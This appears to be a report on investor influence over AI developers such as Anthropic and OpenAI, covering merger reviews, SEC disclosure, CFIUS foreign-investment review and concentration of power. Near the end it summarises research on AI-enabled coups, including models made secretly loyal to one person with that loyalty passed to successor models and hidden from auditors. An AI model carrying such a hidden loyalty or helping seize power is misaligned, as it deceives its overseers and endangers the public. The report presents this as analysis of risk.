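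The internal documents are the best evidence for this conclusion. The argument about other investors is weaker, because Amazon and Google sometimes want the same thing. They compete to supply Anthropic with chips, but both gain if Anthropic launches new models on their clouds as soon as it launches them itself. Two investors with similar consultation rights might then reinforce each other's influence.

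### Why Microsoft's influence over OpenAI didn't count

The CMA began looking at Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023, soon after Altman's dismissal and return. It suspected that Microsoft's part in those events showed a new level of control. The CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) shows that the authority formally opened the case on March 4, 2025, after fifteen months of substantive work, and announced its decision the next day.

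Microsoft acknowledged during the inquiry that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI since 2019. This helped Microsoft, because the four-month limit for reviewing the 2019 investment had passed long ago. The CMA could therefore review the partnership only if Microsoft had since moved from material influence to de facto control, which Microsoft denied.

OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control over it, but its account changed. In September 2024 it described Microsoft's position in relation to five "critical inputs", and it later gave examples of how Microsoft had used them as leverage. The published decision redacts most of these examples. OpenAI was also preparing a restructuring that required Microsoft's consent, so it had a reason to want the regulator to take Microsoft's power seriously. The CMA examined internal documents from both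 companies rather than relying on their word.

According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), an investor has de facto control only if it can determine a company's policy. The power to veto some proposals or put pressure on managers may give it only material influence. The CMA found evidence that Microsoft had put strong pressure on OpenAI. Microsoft had used its position as OpenAI's largest funder to influence commercial policy, and its role as supplier had affected OpenAI's work with partners that used other clouds. But OpenAI had also found new investors and arranged bank credit, and it was pursuing Stargate, a data-centre venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX. The CMA called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver" in Altman's return to OpenAI.

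Microsoft's 2019 and 2021 agreements entitled it to appoint a director of the OpenAI nonprofit, but it never did so. The 2023 agreement omitted this right, even though Microsoft was investing another $10 billion.

The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a "high level" of material influence over OpenAI but not control. It gave particular weight to changes that reduced OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft for computing power, including the end of full exclusivity in January 2025, six weeks before the decision. The case would have been harder for Microsoft in late 2023, when it supplied all of OpenAI's computing and no large new investor had arrived. A long inquiry gives companies time to loosen a partnership. Loosening it may be a good outcome if the worry was control, but the earlier arrangement is left without a ruling.

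The CMA also said that finding no merger did not mean it had cleared the partnership of competition concerns. Digital rights campaigners still criticised it for dropping the case, according to National Technology News' *UK competition regulator drops probe into Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*.

### The same partnership in Germany and Brussels

The Bundeskartellamt had already reached a similar result on September 23, 2023, according to its *Case summary of 15 November 2023* (2023). It published the summary two days before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman.

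The Bundeskartellamt assumed in *Cooperation between Microsoft and OpenAI currently not subject to merger control* that Microsoft had gained enough influence over OpenAI to meet the test in German merger law in 2019, or in 2021 at the latest. But OpenAI had no substantial activities in Germany until 2023, so the earlier investments did not require a filing there.

German law also covers a deal that strengthens an existing link between two companies. The authority therefore considered whether Microsoft's $10 billion investment in January 2023 had strengthened such a link, and decided it could not assume so. Its president, Andreas Mundt, said the authority would have to look again if Microsoft's influence increased. The authority also said the two companies remained separate under competition law, so their cooperation was still subject to the ordinary rules on agreements between companies.

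A deal that works like a takeover can still go unreviewed if it falls below a size threshold. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, another AI developer, and obtained rights to its technology. The Bundeskartellamt (2024) called this a de facto takeover but could not review it because it did not meet the national thresholds.

The European Commission assessed Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI under the strictest of the three tests. Fortune (2024) reported in April, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission thought Microsoft did not control OpenAI's direction. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, confirmed this in June. According to The Decoder's *EU regulators eye potential anti-competitive effects of Microsoft's OpenAI partnership*, she said the key question was whether Microsoft had "acquired control on a lasting basis", and that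 a thorough review had shown it had not. Microsoft's consent rights are consistent with this conclusion, because they let it block a merger or a restructuring but not set OpenAI's strategy.

Vestager still worried that such partnerships might become "a disguise for one partner getting a controlling influence over the other", AP reported. The Commission then asked Microsoft's rivals whether the exclusivity clauses harmed competition, according to Fortune's *EU to grill Microsoft rivals about OpenAI investment* (2024). Rules against anti-competitive agreements don't require a change of control, so the Commission can apply them at any time while a contract is in force. Microsoft has since given up much of that exclusivity.

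### Influence that grows by small steps

Britain and Germany both concluded that Microsoft had significant influence over OpenAI, yet neither could review how that influence affected competition. In 2019 the CMA did not think Microsoft's investment was worth investigating, because the industry was young and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. In February 2023 Microsoft sent the CMA a briefing note about its new agreement with OpenAI. The CMA decided not to investigate, because Microsoft probably already had material influence and the agreement had not changed that. By 2025 the CMA was looking for a further increase in Microsoft's influence, and it did not find one.

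Each answer was reasonable when the CMA gave it. But a merger review requires a change in influence and enough local business at the same time, and a cloud company often becomes important to an AI developer years before the developer has many customers. By the time the developer is large enough for a review, the supplier may only be adding to influence it already has.

Suppose Tarn's cloud provider gains material influence over Tarn in 2027, when Tarn sells nothing in the UK. The provider becomes Tarn's exclusive supplier in 2029 and obtains a veto over large loans in 2031, by which time Tarn has £2 billion of UK turnover. If the provider still can't determine Tarn's policy, the CMA can't review any of this as a merger, because the provider's level of influence changed only in 2027, when Tarn was too small to qualify.

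In Britain, the CMA can treat a series of transactions within two years as if they had all happened on the date of the last one. This helps when an investor crosses a threshold through several quick purchases, but Microsoft's investments in OpenAI stretched over three and a half years, from 2019 to January 2023. Germany's rule on strengthening an existing link looks better suited to influence that grows slowly, though even a $10 billion investment did not trigger it.

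The timing problem explains the other three British decisions less well. Microsoft had very little influence over Mistral, and the CMA found that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. It rejected the Amazon case because Anthropic's UK business was too small, regardless of whether Amazon had influence. The small steps by which influence grew explain only the OpenAI decision and do not show that the British test fails in general.

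They could still matter at Anthropic, where Google's investment has grown about tenfold since the CMA's decision and Amazon's has grown from $4 billion to $18 billion. Anthropic would now almost certainly pass the turnover test, because its revenue was $33.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and it would need to earn only about 0.4% of that in the UK to exceed £100 million.

If the CMA looked at Google again, it could treat any material influence gained since November 2024 as new. With Amazon, it would first have to decide whether the company already had material influence by 2024, which it left open. If Amazon did, the CMA is probably too late to review that influence and could act only if Amazon moved to de facto control. Anthropic's larger cash reserves and wider choice of suppliers also make it less clear that either investor's influence has grown with its investment.

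### The cost of catching more deals

Governments could address the timing problem by reviewing each significant increase in influence or by lowering the size thresholds. Critics usually object that this would burden ordinary venture investment. Venture funds routinely receive consultation rights and vetoes over large loans, and they often buy more shares in each funding round. Anthropic's other investors had consultation rights like Google's. A start-up with three months of cash can't easily wait for officials to decide whether a small investor's influence has grown slightly.

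Investors already find the British rules too uncertain. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb told the British government, in *CGSH response to DBT competition reform consultation*, that the broad material influence threshold can make it unclear whether the CMA could review a deal. UK Private Capital, which represents investment funds, wants the government to consider replacing the share of supply test with one based on market share, as other countries use. This change would stop the CMA from describing two companies' products in an unusual way to reach the 25% threshold.

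The objection is strongest against a rule that covers every investor. A fund that owns 10% of Tarn and supplies it with nothing has much less leverage than a cloud company with the same stake, a computing contract and a rival model. A review limited to very large investments by major suppliers or competitors would exempt almost all venture deals.

Britain has had a similar rule since 2025, but it is based on percentage thresholds. The CMA can designate a very powerful digital company as having "strategic market status". Such a company must report a deal worth at least £25 million before completing it if the deal would raise its stake in a business with UK links past 15%, 25% or 50% of the shares or votes. The CMA designated Google in October 2025. Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic, so its purchases in 2026 did not reach the 15% threshold.

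Lowering that threshold to 10% would not have covered them either, because Google had already passed 10% before its designation. Requiring a report for every purchase above a certain value would have worked better, since Google spent billions of dollars at a time.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Recent British reforms have mostly aimed to make the CMA's powers more predictable rather than wider. The CMA revised its guidance on jurisdiction in October 2025. Linklaters' *Government proposes amends to UK competition regime* explains that in January 2026 the government proposed replacing the illustrative criteria for material influence and share of supply with exhaustive lists.

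For AI developers, the effect depends on what the lists include. A list of only votes and board seats would have excluded nearly everything the CMA examined in its four decisions, while one that kept supply contracts, loans and consultation rights would change much less.

The CMA welcomed the proposals as refinements rather than fundamental reform. Cleary Gottlieb's *Our Response to the UK Department for Business and Trade's Consultation* (2026) called them "directionally correct" but argued for more predictability. Keir Starmer's government, which proposed them, has since left office. The UK government's *Refining our competition regime* says officials are still analysing the responses.

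In 2014 the European Commission proposed extending merger review to minority stakes that created a "competitively significant link" with a competitor, supplier or customer. Stakes of about 20% would have qualified, and so would stakes between 5% and 20% that came with, for example, a board seat or access to commercially sensitive information. Amazon and Google both own between 5% and 20% of Anthropic and, as its cloud distributors, see some of its prices, so their investments might well have qualified. The Commission later set the proposal aside, partly because of the burden on companies.

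The Commission's new merger guidelines are more modest. According to Mondaq's *A new playbook for EU merger control*, the Commission explicitly recognised in its April 2026 draft that non-controlling shareholdings, and investors with stakes in several competitors, may reduce competition. The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026) reports that the Commission adopted the final guidelines in December and that they apply to mergers notified from January 1, 2027.

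Merger guidelines affect how the Commission assesses a merger, not which deals it can review. Reed Smith's *Competitiveness, resilience and sustainability at forefront of EU's draft merger guidelines* notes that the draft left the underlying legal test unchanged. If Google took over another AI developer, the Commission could consider how Google's 13.4% stake in Anthropic might weaken competition further. But it still could not open a merger review of that stake alone unless Google gained decisive influence over Anthropic.

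## What outsiders can see: company filings, court records and foreign-investment review

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority can order companies to hand over documents, yet it learned about Google's side letter with Anthropic eighteen months after the companies signed it. Journalists and researchers have no such power, so they learn what an investor is allowed to do only when someone publishes the terms, which private companies rarely have to do.

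### How private terms become public

A company that sells shares only to institutions and wealthy individuals normally doesn't have to publish a prospectus. In the United States it files a short notice with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The notice gives the amount raised and the names of directors and executives, but not the investors' names or rights. Side letters and shareholder agreements are usually confidential.

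Companies' own announcements disclose little about investors' rights. Anthropic (2025) named the main investors in its $13 billion funding round and gave the $183 billion valuation, but not what the investors could ask of the company. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reported in April that Amazon was investing at a $350 billion valuation and might add $20 billion later. Anthropic's filing in October gave the detailed conditions for the later investment.

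Leaks sometimes come before filings. In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* cited two unnamed people about the founders' extra votes, and the October filing confirmed their account.

Courts and regulators have revealed more. Court filings disclosed the 15% cap on Google's stake in Anthropic, and Musk's lawsuit made public years of messages between Microsoft and OpenAI. But plaintiffs choose exhibits that help their case, and both the FTC and the CMA left business secrets out of what they published.

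A business partner's filing can also reveal a contract. Engadget's *The SpaceX IPO plans are now public* reported that, according to SpaceX's prospectus, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029. Anthropic published its own prospectus months later.

### Anthropic's 33 exhibits

A stock market listing reveals far more than any of these routes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, came with 33 exhibits. The groups Rijo lists account for 32 of them.

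| Exhibits | Number |
|---|---|
| Charter and bylaws | 5 |
| Sample stock certificate and investors' rights agreement | 2 |
| Financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google | 5 |
| Other contracts, including the Broadcom chip lease, a credit agreement, two charity proxies and a stockholders' agreement | 14 |
| Trust agreement and founder agreement | 2 |
| Auditors' letter and consents, and a list of subsidiaries | 4 |

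Less than three weeks before the filing, loops could only guess that the trust agreement contained some way for shareholders to dissolve the trust. After the filing, readers could check, and within two days Mowshowitz published his reading of the founders' and employees' power over the trust.

The list includes the Broadcom lease but no cloud contract with Amazon, Google, Microsoft or SpaceXAI, so readers have to rely on Anthropic's summaries of those. SEC rules generally let a company leave out contracts made in the ordinary course of business, unless it depends on them substantially. Anthropic may have decided that it doesn't depend that heavily on any one cloud provider. The list also doesn't mention the Google side letter that the CMA examined in 2024. The companies may have ended it or moved its terms into another agreement.

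Google signed that letter in October 2022, four years before Anthropic published any of its investor agreements. By the time it published them, Anthropic no longer depended on any single investor's money. The exhibits are therefore a better guide to the terms of 2026 than to those of earlier years, when investors probably had the most leverage.

### What a company may black out

Anthropic replaced parts of its commercial agreements with asterisks. Rijo found that the company had withheld the price of each group of chips, the revenue targets tied to Google's funding, the capacity levels tied to Amazon's funding, and several conversion prices.

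Item 601(b)(10)(iv) of Regulation S-K, the SEC's list of what companies must disclose, lets a company redact information from the contracts it files on two conditions. The information must not be material, meaning a reasonable investor would be unlikely to consider it important in deciding whether to buy or sell. The company must also customarily and actually treat it as private or confidential.

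Before March 2019, companies mostly had to apply to the SEC to keep parts of a contract secret, according to the SEC's *Confidential Treatment Applications Submitted Pursuant to Rules 406 and 24b-2*. Since then they have been able to redact contracts without applying. At first they could do this only if they also expected disclosure to harm them competitively, but the SEC dropped this condition in November 2020, as Troutman Pepper's *SEC Eliminates "Competitive Harm" Requirement for Confidential Treatment of Material Contracts* explains.

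SEC staff may still ask for the full document and then question the cuts in a letter, according to Skadden's *Guide to Maintaining Confidentiality of Commercially Sensitive Information in Agreements* (2023). The company can ask the staff to return or destroy the full copy afterwards, so the public won't see it unless they object.

Google's revenue targets easily meet the second condition. The first is more debatable, because up to $20 billion depended on conditions like these when Anthropic filed. Anthropic can argue that investors know the targets exist and that it has historically exceeded them, so they would learn little more from the exact figures. That may be a fair answer for someone deciding whether to buy the shares, but the figures matter a great deal for judging Google's leverage, since an easy target gives Google almost none and a hard one could give it a lot. The SEC's rule protects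 people who buy and sell shares, and what others need to know is not part of its test.

### How non-voting investors stay out of the ownership tables

A listed company has to publish a table of its large shareholders and describe its dealings with them. Under the SEC's rules, a large shareholder is someone who holds more than 5% of a class of voting securities. Amazon and Google hold non-voting Class N stock in Anthropic, under ownership caps of 12% and 14.99%. Cape Fear Advisors found that, as a result, Anthropic's largest business relationships appear outside the sections of its prospectus meant to show dealings with major shareholders. The prospectus does give Amazon's and Google's stakes elsewhere.

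Whether shares carry votes also affects how their sales are reported. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, sold 830,000 shares for about $75 million on November 27 (Rao, 2026, *Form 4*). Officers, directors and anyone who owns more than 10% of a listed voting class must report such trades within two business days. Amazon owns far more of Anthropic than Rao does but probably doesn't have to file these reports, because its shares have no votes. Outsiders might learn of a sale by Amazon only from its next quarterly report.

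### Eighteen ties, four with names on both sides

Most of Anthropic's large partners also file reports with the SEC, so a reader can look for the same relationship in both companies' filings. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's amended prospectus of November 10 with everything its partners had filed in 2026. The firm counted each relationship separately, so Google's shares in Anthropic and its cloud contract with the company were two ties.

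| Who names the other side | Ties | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 | Amazon, Broadcom, SpaceX and the data-centre company Nscale |
| Only Anthropic | 8 | Nvidia |
| Only the partner | 4 | Akamai |
| Neither | 2 | The cloud company CoreWeave; an unnamed lessor with a $1.1 billion warrant (a right to buy shares) |

Even the four are hard to follow over time. Broadcom and SpaceX named Anthropic in documents about particular events, but in their quarterly reports they wrote "our customer" and "Customer B". Only Amazon used Anthropic's name in its latest regular report.

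The size of the contract relative to the supplier's revenue seems to explain much of this. Cape Fear Advisors divided the yearly value of Anthropic's commitment to each of seven suppliers by that supplier's revenue. The four suppliers with a result of 39% or more all named Anthropic somewhere. Google's parent, Alphabet, at 4.1%, and Microsoft, at 2.1%, did not. Alphabet described a $20 billion commitment to "a private company". Companies report what matters to their own shareholders, and $16.5 billion a year is a modest contract for Alphabet. The biggest companies can therefore disclose the least about deals that are very large for the developer.

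The comparison has several weaknesses. The pattern rests on seven companies, and Amazon, at 1.5%, doesn't fit it. Counting Google's shares and cloud contract as one tie would change the totals. Nvidia named Anthropic in November 2025, just before the period began, and CoreWeave did so in press releases that didn't count as filings. Some partners don't file with the SEC at all, so in those cases the two sides could never have named each other in SEC filings. The count also records only whether a company names its partner, which it can do without disclosing anything useful about the contract. A missing name doesn't show that anyone broke a rule.

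### OpenAI and SpaceX

OpenAI has published nothing like Anthropic's exhibits. It gave the SEC a confidential draft of its prospectus in June 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). Companies must make such drafts public at least 15 days before they start presenting the shares to investors, so OpenAI's may never come out if it abandons the listing. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI was expecting to list in 2026 but now plans to do so in the first half of 2027.

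Until then, outsiders have OpenAI's charter, Microsoft's financial reports, the evidence from Musk's lawsuit and the commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The lawsuit evidence includes private messages, so it shows more about how Microsoft used its influence than anything in Anthropic's filing does, though it shows less about the current contracts.

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, listed its shares in 2026 and is the closest comparison with Anthropic. It published an American prospectus with exhibits and, for European buyers, a *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026). Readers can also compare versions of the American filing. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* used a deleted passage to estimate how quickly SpaceX's AI data centres pay for themselves.

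### Foreign investors: a test that looks beyond votes

American merger rules are based on who can vote for directors, while the country's foreign-investment rules also cover what an investor may learn and which decisions it may take part in. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign deals for risks to national security. It can impose conditions, and the president can block a deal.

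CFIUS can review any deal that gives a foreign investor control of an American business. *Control*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines control broadly as the power to decide important matters through votes, board seats, a special share, contracts or other means.

Since February 2020 it has also been able to review some investments without control. The target must be a "TID U.S. business", which deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Covered investment*, the investor must also receive at least one of three things:

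- access to material technical information that isn't public
- a board seat, an observer seat or the right to nominate a director
- involvement in important decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data, other than by voting shares

Suppose that a foreign state's investment fund buys 5% of Tarn, the invented AI developer, in non-voting shares, and that Tarn's models count as critical technology.

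| What the fund gets besides its shares | Merger filing? | Can CFIUS review it? |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly accounts | No | No |
| Notice that Tarn has finished training a model, without technical details | No | No |
| Tarn's unpublished training methods | No | Yes |
| A board observer | No | Yes |
| A right to be consulted before Tarn releases a model | No | Probably |

If the fund receives only the accounts, it is a passive investor however much it pays, because financial results aren't technical information. The notice about training doesn't change this. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Material nonpublic technical information* gives the example of a fund that doesn't have access because it is told when a company completes a prototype but receives no technical details. But if a side letter entitles the fund to Tarn's training methods, the same 5% stake becomes reviewable.

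The timing of the side letter makes little difference because the 2020 final rules in the Federal Register also let CFIUS review later changes in a foreign investor's rights. If the fund bought its shares in 2027 and obtained an observer seat in 2030, the seat could bring the investment under review. Influence that grows in this way is much harder to address under British merger law.

The test also has gaps. Frontier models may not count as critical technology, a category mostly limited to technology under certain export controls. The US government adopted controls on the most advanced models in January 2025 but dropped them before companies had to comply. If Tarn qualified only because it held sensitive personal data, access to its training methods might not count, although an observer seat still would.

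Foreign investors can also invest through an American fund. The Code of Federal Regulations gives an example in which a foreign investor has a seat on such a fund's advisory board but no control over its investments and no rights at the company. CFIUS can't review that stake. Filing is voluntary for many deals, though CFIUS can open a review without a filing.

The Trump administration has encouraged foreign investors to remain passive. In its February 2025 investment policy, published in the Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents (2025), it welcomes stakes from "all foreign persons" if the stakes carry no governance rights, managerial influence or access to private technical information.

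### Gulf state funds in AI developers

MGX, an investment firm that Abu Dhabi launched with its state fund Mubadala and the technology company G42, owns stakes in three competing developers. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that MGX co-led a $30 billion round at Anthropic and a $122 billion round at OpenAI, and joined a $20 billion round at xAI. It also bought more shares in Anthropic's IPO. Qatar's state fund has invested in Anthropic more than once, according to Zawya's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*.

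MGX told Bloomberg that its Anthropic stake had gained about $20 billion at the closing price on November 19. The stake must be worth more than the gain, so MGX probably owns more than 1% of the company. The shares it bought in the IPO carry votes, but votes that fall far short of control don't meet the CFIUS test. An observer, access to technical information or a say in decisions at any of the three developers could meet it, but no public document seems to show whether MGX has any of these. CFIUS might know, but the law generally forbids it to publish what companies tell it, so outsiders can't tell whether it has looked.

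Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, accuses Anthropic of a double standard. In May 2026 the company argued that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments in AI, without mentioning that Abu Dhabi, an authoritarian monarchy, owned part of Anthropic. The charge of inconsistency is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that Abu Dhabi influences Anthropic's decisions.

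In July 2025 WIRED reported on a leaked memo in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that the company would seek Gulf money. He worried that the prospect of investment in later rounds could give these investors some "soft power" and make their requests harder to refuse. CFIUS's list of three rights doesn't cover this kind of leverage, because an investor needs no contractual right to hint that it might not invest again. The danger is smaller at Anthropic, now that its shares are publicly traded, than at OpenAI, which is still seeking up to $20 billion from private investors.

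### What state AI laws ask about owners

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI developers, but only New York's seems to require a list of owners. California's SB 53 does not, and summaries of the Illinois law describe safety plans and independent audits but mention no ownership list. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both make large developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, according to Davis Polk. New York also requires a public report with each new frontier model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

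Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York now uses revenue to decide which developers count as large. From January 1, 2027, these developers must file a disclosure statement with a state office. Under New York General Business Law's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a private company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must name only owners of 50% or more. The penalty for not filing, or for leaving false information uncorrected, is $1,000 a day, a trivial amount for companies of this size.

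While OpenAI stays private, it would have to list Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation, and probably SoftBank. The public might not see the list, because the names of developers that have filed are all the law clearly requires the office to publish. The statement also doesn't have to cover vetoes, observer seats, side letters or cloud contracts.

The higher threshold for listed companies makes some sense because they already report their large shareholders to the SEC, but the SEC's ownership table covers only holders of voting stock. Amazon and Google own too little of Anthropic to appear on New York's list, and they don't have to appear in the SEC's table because their shares have no votes.

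## What these arrangements mean for the concentration of power in AI

Power over AI would be highly concentrated if a few people could decide what the most capable systems do and nobody else could stop them. An investor without votes might contribute to this by owning part of several rival developers, learning a rival's technical secrets, making it expensive to delay a model for safety reasons, or using privately agreed rights to influence what a system does. Each route involves several steps, and the evidence is much stronger for the early steps than for the later ones.

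### Suppliers that own part of several developers

Overlapping stakes concentrate power only if a supplier owns part of several leading developers, has some influence over each, and uses that influence to favour one of them or to reduce competition between them.

In November 2025 Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a compilation of funding announcements. In February 2026 OpenAI announced investments of $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from Nvidia. OpenAI is still private and doesn't publish a list of its shareholders, so for most of its investors the amounts invested are a better guide to ownership than percentage stakes.

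| Supplier | In Anthropic | In OpenAI | In other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Up to $5 billion promised in 2025, plus shares bought at the listing | About 27% | Bonds convertible into under 1% of Mistral |
| Nvidia | Up to $10 billion promised in 2025, plus $10 billion at the listing | $30 billion announced | Joined a funding round at xAI, now part of SpaceX |
| Amazon | 14.6%, plus convertible notes | $15 billion at first, and up to $35 billion more on conditions | Develops its own Nova models |
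| Google | 13.4%, including $10 billion of shares bought at the listing | No stake reported | Invested in SpaceX in 2015; develops its own Gemini models |

The $26.0 billion sale of non-voting stock at Anthropic's listing increased the overlap, though Microsoft's part in it was small. Google, Nvidia and AMD paid $22.5 billion of the total, so Microsoft, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC's investment arm together paid about $3.5 billion. AMD also has an ownership tie to OpenAI, because in October 2025 it gave OpenAI the right to buy up to about 10% of AMD as OpenAI installs AMD's chips.

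The same companies also distribute rival products. Customers buy both Claude and OpenAI's GPT models through clouds run by Amazon, Microsoft and Google, according to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*.

These suppliers' stakes give them different incentives. Even if Microsoft paid its full $5 billion and those shares have quadrupled in value, it probably owns no more than about 2% of Anthropic. For every dollar of profit that moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, Microsoft would lose 27 cents and gain about two cents, so it still has good reason to want OpenAI to win. Nvidia sells chips to both and earns more when developers try to outspend each other, so it has little reason to want them to agree to spend less. That makes it unlikely to organize a cartel, but it may also mean that one of the industry's largest investors gains from a race.

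There is no public evidence that any supplier has used its stakes to coordinate rival developers. Overlapping ownership may even help keep several of them in business. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that AI was unlikely to become a winner-take-all market, because most institutional investors would in effect own a bit of every big AI company. A chip shortage seems a more realistic danger. If Nvidia can't supply everyone, it has to choose which developer gets ahead, and that power doesn't depend on owning shares.

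Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic's prospectus calls the conflicts of interest in its partnerships with Amazon, Google and Microsoft "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this one shows only that harm is possible. Lina Khan, the former FTC chair, gave a similar warning in the week of the listing, but the staff who carried out her inquiry took no position on whether anyone had broken the law.

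### Seeing a rival's technical plans

An investor could gain power from a developer's secrets if it obtained them, passed them to the people who build its own models, and used them to establish a lasting lead.

The FTC staff study shows that cloud companies have obtained secrets from the AI developers they partner with. At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's output. This is some evidence that the secrets reach the cloud companies' own model builders, though the contract may well have allowed such training.

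There is only weak evidence that investing in an AI developer gives the investor a lead in AI. Amazon has invested in Anthropic and supplied it since 2023, but in June 2026 Axios still ranked Anthropic, not Amazon, first in the AI race, ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX. Google's models are stronger than Amazon's, but Google was a leading AI research company long before it invested in Anthropic, so outsiders can't tell how much, if anything, it has learned from the partnership.

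Secrets may become more valuable as AI takes over AI research. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company's core plan is to have AI improve itself, and that the company will lose to its rivals if this plan fails. A competitor that learned how to do this a few months early might improve its own models much faster.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how the leader in such a race might make its advantage permanent. It could buy up scarce resources such as semiconductor materials, sign exclusive deals for sites to generate power, file enormous numbers of patents, or shape regulation in its favour. Google and Amazon already have the money to do much of this, so a leaked method might matter more if they obtained it than if a small start-up did.

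### Making a safety delay expensive

Funding tied to a revenue target could weaken safety if the developer needed the money, delaying a model would make it miss the target, and its managers cut testing short to avoid the delay.

Google's last $10 billion for Anthropic depends on revenue, but Anthropic could easily do without it. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If a delayed model had cut that revenue by a tenth and costs had stayed the same, the loss would have been about $2.3 billion. That is four times as large, but still less than 1% of the roughly $250 billion that Anthropic has after its share sales.

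The cloud contracts probably put more pressure on Anthropic than the funding conditions do. The payments due in the year to September 2027 average about $194 million a day, and Anthropic owes them whether or not it has a new model on sale. If it delayed a new model by three months, nearly $18 billion would come due in that time. Existing models would still bring in money, but a company with bills this large can't let its sales fall for long.

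Ordinary shareholders now add to the pressure on Anthropic. They will be watching whether it can stop relying on constant funding from investors and suppliers, according to *Anthropic is public, now comes the hard part* (Phillips, 2026). Critics interviewed in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (McQue, 2026) expect the listing to test whether the company still puts safety ahead of commercial success.

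Competition may matter more than any investor. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic won't slow frontier development on its own and wants the industry to slow down together. If so, removing Google's revenue targets would change little.

The route is more plausible for a developer that is short of cash, like the fictional developer Tarn. OpenAI in 2022 is the closest real case, because it expanded its sales team while Microsoft's next investment was in doubt. But nobody has shown that OpenAI cut safety work because of that doubt.

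### Steering a powerful system through private rights

The most alarming possibility is that an investor has a private right over what a powerful AI system does or who may use it, the developer complies, and nobody who might object finds out.

Investors clearly hold private rights, but the known ones concern advice, notice, debt and the sale of the company. The simultaneous-release clause in the FTC staff study comes closest to control over a model, and it affects when customers get the model but not how it behaves.

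An investor may not need a contractual right to affect a developer. In *The week that changed AI*, Nolan (2026) traces a US government crackdown on Anthropic to a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Whatever Jassy intended, publishing every contract and side letter between the two companies would not have revealed that Amazon could affect Anthropic in this way.

### What research on AI-enabled coups says

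*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), the best-known study of how AI could help someone seize power, is mostly about people inside AI companies and governments. It argues that a very small group, or even one person, could take over a state, including an established democracy, by using AI that outperforms top human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking.

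AI could concentrate power in three ways. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, but AI systems could replace these people and obey only one leader. A few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves. And someone could build AI systems that appear to serve an institution but are secretly loyal to somebody else.

A secret loyalty could spread from one generation of models to the next. A chief executive might tell the AI systems that do the company's research to make the next model secretly loyal. That model would help build the same loyalty into its successor, and years later the army might buy robots that run on one of its descendants. Davidson and colleagues thought in April 2025 that doing this unnoticed would still be very difficult because it required a lot of work by human engineers. Automating AI research would remove that obstacle. Outside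 auditors might also miss the loyalty if they had weaker AI than the company or couldn't see its training data.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next system before anyone else. Without oversight, they could gradually use it to gain power for themselves.

Davidson and colleagues name leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to stage such a coup. They say a secret loyalty could also serve a government official, a senior employee or a foreign adversary, but neither list includes investors.

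An investor with only shares and contracts seems poorly placed to plant a secret loyalty in a model, because it would need help from someone who can change how the model is trained. A side letter would be a poor way to get that help, since no court would enforce a promise to help overthrow a government and the letter would be evidence of the plot. A foreign state's investment fund is a partial exception, because the state behind it could also be an adversary. American foreign-investment rules on access to technical information are aimed at roughly this danger.

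Investors could still make a coup easier without intending to. Davidson and colleagues think the risk is much higher if one project is far ahead of the others. Suppliers that put most of their money and chips into one developer could help create such a lead.

Ownership could also concentrate power without a coup. About half of the world's output, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour, and Davidson and colleagues suggest that a similar fraction might one day pay for AI labour instead. The owners of the leading developers would then receive a lot of money that now goes to workers, and a non-voting share entitles its holder to as much of that money as a voting share.

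### The case for stakes without votes

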